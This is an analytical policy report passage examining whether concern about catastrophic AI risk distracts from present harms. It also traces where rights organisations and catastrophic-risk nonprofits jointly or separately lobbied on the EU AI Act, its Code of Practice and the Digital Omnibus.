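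## Does attention to catastrophe reduce attention to present harms?

Critics of the catastrophic-risk camp often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Researchers have since tested the effect on the public fairly well, but they know much less about the effect on legislators and drafters, which matters more to the critics' argument.

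### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in three of the four groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to human survival, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content.

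Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In the first study, they answered whether AI would cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed likelihood with severity, so in the second study participants rated likelihood within ten years and impact separately. In the third study, they answered all three questions.

If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale. The p-values account for the many hypotheses the researchers tested, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

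| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | Not reported | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of present harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of present harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

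The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't make people think it less capable of causing present harm, and in the first study they made people think it more capable of doing so. In every group, participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which critics of the catastrophic-risk camp would predict and which narrowly misses significance. The fall did not recur in the third study, which deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. But the third study had no British participants, so it did not retest the result in a group that made up half of the second study's sample.

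The paper's title is therefore a little firmer than its results. Hoes and Gilardi say they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, and years of news coverage could affect people differently.

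### An early test with public data

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher had already examined five kinds of evidence from outside the laboratory for signs that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms. The researcher called each kind weak on its own, and disclosed being closer to the catastrophic-risk camp.

The best evidence that attention to catastrophe did not reduce attention to present harms comes from policy. After months of publicity about extinction, President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.

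The researcher then used Google search data since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects, after allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.49. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.2, though the interval included zero. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3.

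The model assumes that nothing else drives both kinds of search. This is unlikely, because a television debate between a rights campaigner and someone worried about extinction would lead viewers to look up both. The model also implies that interest in existential risk reduced searches for Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, which is hard to believe. The researcher who ran the analysis named copyright as the only topic that may have lost attention, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative, with an interval that excluded zero.

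Critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster during the months of publicity about extinction. This may have been partly because they argued against the extinction warnings, in which case the publicity helped them. Grants did not fall either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so any effect on funding might not have shown by then.

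The last comparison was with environmental campaigns, where people rarely complain that climate change distracts from air pollution. The researcher doubted that this proved much, because rich countries had already reduced their air pollution before they began to worry about climate change, and pollution might have fallen faster if climate change had not competed for attention.

The researcher, who is sympathetic to the catastrophic-risk camp, also conceded that Bletchley was some evidence of crowding out, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophe. The researcher offered the usual defence that an international summit should deal with global dangers, but still found the clearest sign of crowding out in the summit's programme rather than in public opinion.

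### What moves the public, and what the news covers

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made respondents choose between messages about AI, whereas Hoes and Gilardi let respondents express concern about every risk at once. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked for the most and least compelling message in each set. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

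Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people didn't reject every message about mass death. With only three messages per theme, wording could affect the ranking. For example, one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental-health theme.

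Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to act on existential risk, and they recommend talking about jobs and children because warnings of extinction haven't mobilised the public. They report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" picked up only in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. A message that so few people found compelling is unlikely to have distracted the public. If catastrophic-risk campaigners take the advice, they will campaign on the rights organisations' subjects, where they could be useful allies or much better-funded rivals.

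News coverage has also favoured present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines 16,312 articles reporting negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half covered risks to society, mainly economic harm and political deception. A third covered legal and rights-related risks, with discrimination and privacy each appearing in about 13% of all articles. Existential risk appeared in 7% of all articles and 9% of those from European outlets.

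The figures are approximate. The sample was in English and left out most articles behind paywalls. An AI model sorted the articles, and it put about 15% of the items in a test sample into a plainly wrong category. An average over almost three years could also hide a burst of stories about extinction in mid-2023, when the British government was planning its summit. But *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading US newspapers, also finds more emphasis on current effects than on speculative futures in later coverage.

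AI as a whole may be taking attention from other subjects. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, compared mentions of AI and climate change in more than 1,600 English-language outlets. AI coverage rose sharply in 2025 and stayed at around 10%, while climate change got little attention. This doesn't show that AI coverage displaced climate coverage, but if AI does take news space from other subjects, climate campaigners could easily be the ones who lose coverage, rather than digital-rights groups.

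### What legislators put in their reports

Evidence about legislative agendas bears more directly on the charge, although most of it is American. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks in academic literature with those in the reports of all 18 US state AI committees that had published one. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61% of the state reports and 70% of the academic documents. AI pursuing its own goals appeared in none of the state reports and 48% of the academic documents. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 13% of the state reports and 57% of the academic documents.

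Nearly all these reports date from 2023 to 2025, when warnings of extinction were well known, so concern about catastrophe evidently did not take over the agenda in state capitals. One of the researchers works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, but the finding hardly supports that organisation's complaint. If anything competed with present harms for attention, it was the benefits of AI, which the committees discussed in more depth than its risks in every sector. Eleven committees wanted to use AI for economic growth.

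The MIT AI Risk Initiative used an AI model to rate about 1,000 governance documents, mostly proposals from the US federal government. Security, privacy, transparency and reliability were among the best-covered risks. Environmental harm, concentration of power, the welfare of AI systems and interactions between many AI systems were among the least covered. Drafters seem to have preferred subjects that regulators already knew how to handle, whether or not the harm was speculative.

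### Why public attention is the wrong measure

The claim that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms is about institutions as well as readers. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the headline experiments as showing that the claim "simply is not true". But a later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals and leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

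Participants in the experiments could rate every harm ten out of ten, but a two-day summit has limited time, and an hour spent on loss of control leaves the same people an hour less for welfare fraud software. The Code's compulsory list could have been longer, but each entry meant more work for companies whose signatures the Commission wanted. Voters could therefore be equally worried about both kinds of harm while officials gave one of them nearly all the places on an agenda or list.

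Public concern also has a limited effect on officials in this field. When Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Officials and organised interests mostly decide the outcome on issues that voters rank low. So even if catastrophe headlines had changed people's minds, this might not have influenced drafting committees.

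Officials' time is also scarce. A committee chair in the UK Parliament asked Viscount Camrose, then a minister responsible for AI, whether the government had shifted its emphasis to safety since its 2023 policy paper. Camrose acknowledged the shift and said that much of the government's effort had since gone into its AI safety institute and the Bletchley summit. This is a good example of catastrophic risk taking up capacity that a government might have used for something else. But the 2023 paper had stressed innovation, so the work that lost out wasn't necessarily on rights.

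### How to test a drafting process

A proper test would start with every submission on each draft of a text. Researchers would record each organisation's camp and what it asked for, clause by clause, then compare the requests with the changes in the next draft. The important comparison is between clauses where the two camps' requests competed and clauses where only rights organisations asked for anything. If rights organisations failed equally often on both, the catastrophic-risk nonprofits probably weren't the obstacle. If they failed mainly where the requests competed, the charge would be much stronger. For summits, the equivalent records would be rejected session proposals and the names of organisations that asked for an invitation and didn't get one.

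Nobody appears to have published such a dataset for the Code, the summits or the Council of Europe's treaty. Researchers have done parts of the work elsewhere:

- **Positions:** *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) uses submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, which drew 1,216 contributions, to compare what businesses and other groups wanted.
- **Influence on a law:** Loehr (2022), in *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, used computer-assisted text analysis to study how interest groups shaped the AI Act through its consultation.
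- **Officials' responses:** Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, sorted the respondents to AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States by type, and found little sign that officials had used their comments.
- **Meetings:** Corporate Europe Observatory counted meetings about the AI Act in 2023 and found that 66% of those with members of the European Parliament, and 86% of those with senior Commission officials, were with corporate interests.

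These studies mostly separate companies from everyone else, or sort organisations by legal type, so they can't show whether one group of nonprofits displaced another. The 2020 consultation also took place before catastrophic risk received much political attention.

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, comes closest to the necessary method. It compares positions in the 2020 consultation with the AI Act as adopted in 2024. Requests that officials could turn into duties and procedures, such as rules on oversight, matched the final law better than broad statements of values did. Lake attributes this to the demands of legal drafting, not capture by lobbyists, though the comparison can't establish who influenced whom. A test of crowding out would have to allow for the same effect, because legal drafting may remove an appeal to human dignity even when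 no rival request replaces it.

Governments could make the test much easier by publishing who asked for which changes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) received more than 60 submissions on its draft and explains how the text changed in response, but it doesn't identify who asked for what. Researchers could try to get the written submissions on the Code through a freedom-of-information request. *Shifting battlegrounds* used this method to obtain every lobbying document from two consultations on the EU's data protection law. Researchers would still lack a record of what companies told the chairs in the workshops.

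## Where did the two camps press together for binding obligations, and where did they part?

Open letters are the best public record of what each camp asked of lawmakers, because they are dated, state a demand and list their signatories. Between 2022 and 2025, organisations from both camps jointly signed at least three letters about the EU's AI Act. The two camps wrote many more separately, sometimes making the same demand in the same fortnight.

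### General-purpose models, 2021 to 2023

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use. A company selling software to rank job applicants would have had a long list of duties, but the developer of the underlying model would have had almost none, because a model that can do many things has no single use to regulate. Slovenia added an article on general-purpose AI to the member states' draft while chairing their negotiations, according to Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022).

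On 25 October 2022, five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, ten organisations from the two camps wrote together to members of the European Parliament to ask for stronger rules. Open Future's *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022) lists eight rights-focused organisations, including EDRi, Access Now, ECNL and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and two catastrophic-risk nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society. The ten organisations wanted providers of general-purpose systems to meet every requirement that the AI Act would set for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, documentation and accuracy testing. Customers would keep the duties that depend on a particular use, such as human oversight.

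They argued that companies building products on a model can't fix its faults, because they can't inspect its training data or redesign it. Hundreds of products may run on one model. The harms they named were extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, anti-Muslim bias and leaks of personal data, with no mention of extinction or bioweapons. The two nonprofits presumably saw that harms which had already happened could justify rules for advanced models, and the rights organisations stood to gain a requirement that bias be dealt with at its source.

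Individuals from the two camps came together again in April 2023 in a policy brief led by researchers from the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) attacked a clause in the member states' draft that would have let developers escape their duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions. They compared it to privacy notices, which have done little to protect privacy. They also wanted civil society and independent researchers to have a say in how companies test models, so that testing wouldn't become "a superficial checkbox exercise".

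Matthias Spielkamp and Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch signed the brief, and two years later they co-wrote their organisation's paper against longtermism. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also signed, a month before his organisation published its statement on extinction. So did six people from the Centre for the Governance of AI, four from The Future Society and one from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. None of these four nonprofits signed as an institution, though nine other bodies did, including AlgorithmWatch and Mozilla.

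The signatories may have had different models in mind. Gebru and colleagues wanted a definition broad enough to include statistical software that predicts health risks from hospital data or helps allocate welfare benefits. Someone worried about loss of control has little reason to regulate such software. But in April 2023 nobody had to choose between a broad and a narrow definition, because the alternative was to leave the developers out altogether.

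When the Parliament and the member states began their final negotiations that summer, rights organisations published a much longer list of demands. Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* lists a clear set of duties for general-purpose AI providers last, after bans on biometric surveillance, a right to complain and many other demands. Well over 100 organisations signed it, but the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society did not.

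### The last weeks of 2023

The negotiations nearly failed over foundation models. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing a code of conduct for these models instead of rules in the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Spain, which chaired the member states' talks, favoured a compromise with heavier duties for the most powerful models. The next negotiating session was due on 6 December.

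Both camps attacked the three governments' plan, mostly in separate texts. Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* suggested that the governments wanted to protect Aleph Alpha and Mistral, the leading German and French developers. Nicolas Miailhe, who founded The Future Society, argued in Le Monde with Yoshua Bengio and others that binding rules would give European companies a "trust label". Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Gary Marcus also signed open letters, quoted in The Innovator's *The EU AI Act’s Endgame*. They warned that if developers didn't reduce severe risks in the models themselves, nobody would, which might endanger millions of people. They wanted to regulate fewer than 20 companies worldwide.

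Amnesty International argued in terms of rights. In *EU* (2023), its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, accused the three governments of bowing to the technology industry, then discussed welfare decisions, border control and facial recognition. Open Future, a think tank that works on the digital commons, published *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) on 28 November. A petition by the campaign group Avaaz, with more than 250,000 signatures, opposed self-regulation of general-purpose AI and asked for assessments of AI's effects on fundamental rights.

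By 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, had reported that groups "across the ideological spectrum" wanted requirements for developers, naming the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, Open Future and the Future of Life Institute. Researchers, think tanks and civil society groups also signed at least one broader letter, in support of Spain's compromise, according to Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*. But the groups mostly worked in parallel.

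Rights organisations were also campaigning over how governments use AI. On 29 November, Access Now, EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and others wrote to the member states about AI in policing, migration control and national security. Their letter, Access Now's *Council of the E.U. risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), doesn't mention foundation models. With a week left, the largest rights groups had to divide their attention between developers and police forces, while the catastrophic-risk nonprofits could concentrate on developers.

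In that December's deal, the negotiators kept binding rules for general-purpose models. Both camps had asked for these rules, but the result was weaker than their joint demand of 2022 because most providers got far lighter duties than those for high-risk systems. The Parliament and Spain had already wanted rules for foundation models, so the letters probably did more to help them hold their position than to change anyone's mind. Rights organisations did worse on state surveillance. The Act allows police to use live facial recognition in some circumstances and doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

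### The 2025 letter on the Code

In spring 2025 sixteen organisations and individuals sent the next joint letter to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. It concerned the third draft of the Code of Practice, in which the chairs had made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights. ARTICLE 19, CDT Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute, 5Rights Foundation and ECNL signed, as did two catastrophic-risk nonprofits, The Future Society and Pour Demain. The other signatories included Avaaz, the European Writers' Council and several academics.

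They wanted the chairs to put fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent on the list of risks that every company had to assess. In the version published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, they argued that if these risks were optional, companies would pick risks from a menu instead of investigating what their models could do. A European firm building on a model might then get no information about a risk that the developer had chosen not to examine. The Code would also be less useful to other countries as a standard, since it would give them no starting point for investigating rights.

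In a published explanation of the draft, the chairs said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using an approach that many companies had already adopted. This comes close to confirming Hugging Face's earlier suspicion that the drafters had modelled the list on companies' own safety frameworks. The signatories also objected to this reasoning, saying that only one of those frameworks set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse content, and that Meta and Google left out bias and discrimination. They feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shrink the Code so that more companies would sign.

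The Future Society and Pour Demain gave up nothing by signing, because adding discrimination to the list of risks would not have removed weapons or loss of control. Their signatures are still good evidence against the strongest form of the crowding-out charge, because both nonprofits belong to the camp accused of displacing rights and both asked the Commission to put rights back. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI are not among the signatories, which may mean that they disagreed, had other priorities or were not invited.

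The Future of Life Institute's main demand in its German lobbying entry was compulsory testing by independent outsiders. The joint letter's signatories wanted those outsiders to examine discrimination as well. Both camps could therefore support outside testing, but it would have been much more useful to the catastrophic-risk camp if the list of compulsory risks stayed short. An assessor who has to check only for bioweapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control does little to protect a job applicant from discrimination. Under the final Code, companies should have their models evaluated by independent outsiders, unless a model is similar to one already found safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator without success.

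In June 2025 a writer from each camp made a joint case against the companies. Paul Nemitz had been the Commission director responsible for fundamental rights, and Amin Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society. They argued that companies were threatening not to sign the Code in order to weaken it, and noted that Meta had announced its refusal months before the text was finished. They pointed out that the Commission could approve the Code, perhaps in a stricter version, without any company's signature. They also compared the companies to carmakers, which had complained about each new emission limit and then met it. The article does not address which risks should be compulsory, so the writers' agreement that Google has too much access to the drafters does not show that they agreed on what the Code should require.

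The letter's signatories got part of what they wanted in July, when the chairs required companies to consider risks to rights but kept those risks off the compulsory list. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He and several other members also complained that last-minute changes had weakened risk assessment and removed some public transparency. The loss of transparency hurt both camps, since neither can check a company's work if the company doesn't publish it.

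### The treaty and AI liability

The two camps acted together less often outside the rules for general-purpose models. Pour Demain joined the July 2023 civil society protest over the Council of Europe's treaty. As the negotiations entered their final phase, campaigners took their demands about companies and exemptions to EU governments in CAIDP's *Open Letter to CoE AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), without success.

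Liability law looked like a promising subject for the two camps to work on together, because a rule that helps victims sue applies to both a biased credit score and a chemical accident. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In February 2025 it announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025).

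Six organisations objected to the withdrawal in April: the European consumer organisation BEUC, ARTICLE 19, ECNL, CDT Europe, Mozilla and Enforce, a unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. In BEUC's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), they asked the Commission to start work on new rules. Euronews reported that they wanted a simpler path to compensation for everyone affected by AI. No catastrophic-risk nonprofit signed, though three months later The Future Society signed a letter on a different subject that included a complaint about the withdrawal.

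### The Digital Omnibus

That later letter was about the AI Act itself. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that on 3 July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the Commission for a two-year halt to parts of the Act, including its rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Six days later, 43 organisations asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the law. The Future Society was the only catastrophic-risk nonprofit among them. Most of the others were rights and consumer organisations, including Amnesty International, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and BEUC.

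Companies had argued that they couldn't comply in time because the technical standards weren't ready. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) replied that industry was mainly responsible for the delay. It also asked for an impact assessment and a public consultation before any change to the law.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that delayed the high-risk rules but kept the duties on general-purpose models. Rights organisations campaigned against them largely alone. In spring 2026, 40 organisations asked the Parliament and the member states to reject the amendments entirely, in Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*. No catastrophic-risk nonprofit signed. This may be because the proposal no longer threatened the rules these nonprofits cared about most, but BEUC and CDT Europe did not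 sign either, so a missing signature is weak evidence of an organisation's position.

The Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the member states did so on 29 June, according to the German law firm Heuking (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July. The table takes the dates in the Commission's proposal from the Council of the EU and the final dates from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

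| Rules | Date before the Omnibus | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
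| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The two sets of duties therefore take effect at different times. Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers, get access to their models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Just before those powers took effect, it announced an enforcement team of 38 (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). By contrast, people unfairly rejected by recruitment software must wait until December 2027 for the Act's main protections.

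Timing explains much of this pattern, though it also fits the complaint that governments protect rules about catastrophe and sacrifice rules about rights. The duties on model providers already applied when the Commission made its proposal, and a duty that nobody yet has to meet is easier to postpone. The high-risk rules also depended on unfinished standards, which gave companies a practical argument for delay. The rules for general-purpose models protect rights too, at least on paper, so they don't belong to one camp.

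Rights organisations did make some gains. The Commission had proposed dropping the requirement for companies to register systems that they themselves judged not to be high-risk. By spring 2026 both the Parliament and the member states wanted to keep the requirement but have companies submit less information. The new ban also covers two of the harms raised in the 2025 letter on the Code, but it applies to AI systems, whereas the signatories had wanted developers to assess the risk in the underlying models.

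Each camp was now defending its own part of the law, and people concerned with the most advanced models were working on enforcement. Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament signed an open letter asking the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

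### Bans on uses and bans on development

Both camps want governments to impose bans, but usually on different things. Rights organisations want to ban uses of AI, such as emotion recognition, predictive policing and facial recognition in public places. Catastrophic-risk nonprofits have more often tried to stop the development of certain models. In its March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for an "immediate pause" in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and soon had more than 1,100 signatures, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. In an October 2025 statement, the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it.

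The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, tried to combine the two kinds of ban. The Future Society organised it with the French Center for AI Safety and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Bengio, Hinton and Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights commissioner. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system or user may cross. Their examples included mass surveillance and social scoring, as well as help with weapons of mass destruction and systems that copy themselves. No such agreement appears to exist as of early December 2026.

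People could sign a list of examples without agreeing on which mattered most. A ban on development is harder to unite around, because it makes sense only to someone who thinks dangerous systems are likely soon. In November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which had signed the 2022 letter alongside the Future of Life Institute, published a letter from 73 scientists to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They asked her to withdraw her claim that AI would reach human-level reasoning the next year, which they attributed to technology executives' marketing (MLex, 2025). Her forecast looks less far-fetched at the end of 2026 than it did then, though that doesn't make marketing a good basis for policy. The scientists worried that such "AI hype" would lead to harmful policy changes, while the Future of Life Institute feared that governments would act too late.

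### Open models and security agencies

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also divide the camps. Many people who work on catastrophic risk worry that a developer can't recall such a model or stop users from removing its safeguards. Many rights organisations see openness as a check on a few powerful companies. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control can protect society. CDT (2024) told the US government that the benefits of open models were probably substantial, and wanted more rigorous research into how much risk they add beyond that already posed by closed models and the internet.

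Rights organisations don't all agree on this. In 2022, EDRi and Access Now agreed with the Future of Life Institute that developers' duties should apply "regardless of the means" by which they make a system available, which seems to include free downloads. But Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* asked the negotiators in 2023 to allow for the special benefits of open-source development.

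The EU compromised by relieving open models of some duties unless they pose systemic risk. Under the Code, for instance, only open models with systemic risk need model documentation. This gives the catastrophic-risk camp most of what it needs, since the most capable open models stay under the rules, and it spares small developers. Views have also moved closer in the United States. In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, researchers with different positions on open models identified seven areas of emerging consensus, though they spoke only for themselves.

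National security has produced less open argument and less cooperation. Rights organisations opposed the AI Act's national security exemption in both of their 2023 letters, and no catastrophic-risk nonprofit signed either one. Their absence doesn't show that they wanted the exemption, but the two camps deal with security agencies in different roles. An intelligence service can help test whether a model gives useful advice on nerve agents, and the same service may buy surveillance software. A nonprofit that depends on help with such tests has a reason to leave the surveillance issue to others.

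The camps also still differ over which risks companies must assess, and the catastrophic-risk camp is itself partly divided on this. The Future Society and Pour Demain asked for risks to rights to be on the compulsory list. After the chairs had agreed to less than that, Siméon Campos of SaferAI said he considered the Code's drafting a success.

### What brought the camps together

The two camps shared an opponent whenever they wrote a joint letter, usually companies that wanted fewer duties or governments that seemed ready to agree with them. But a shared opponent can't be enough to produce a joint letter, because the camps had the same opponents in November 2023 and still mostly wrote separately. They also had a deadline then, since the next negotiating session was less than three weeks after the three governments' paper. A short deadline may even make a joint letter less likely, because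 ten organisations need longer to agree on a text than one needs to publish its own.

The two camps mostly signed letters together when a rule would serve them both. A duty on developers to manage risk can cover both biased hiring advice and assistance with bioweapons, and an outside assessor can test for each. When companies asked for a halt to the whole AI Act in July 2025, they threatened rules that each camp valued, and The Future Society, from the catastrophic-risk camp, signed the reply. When the Commission narrowed the threat to high-risk systems, no group from that camp signed the next letter.

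The harms listed in the joint letters came almost entirely from the rights agenda. Rights organisations got the nonprofits' support without having to endorse a forecast about superintelligence, and the nonprofits could sign because bias and privacy violations are real problems whatever else AI may do.

But the record of cooperation depends heavily on The Future Society, which signed all three joint letters on the AI Act and is the hardest group to place in either camp. If it counted as rights-focused, the July 2025 letter would no longer be a joint one. The other two still would be, because the Future of Life Institute signed the 2022 letter and Pour Demain signed the other 2025 letter.

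Scarce money gives small organisations a further reason to work together. In *Strength in small numbers*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that works on advanced AI and biotechnology, describes joining several coalitions that also include Access Now, EDRi or Mozilla. It says a coalition is sometimes "the only way into a particular room". It also thinks open letters and public campaigns have become somewhat less effective as politicians in Brussels have grown wary of new regulation.

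Rights organisations looked outside the catastrophic-risk camp for allies against the Omnibus. They joined forces with climate and labour groups, whose protections faced cuts in the same wave of deregulation, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Standing up for safeguards*.
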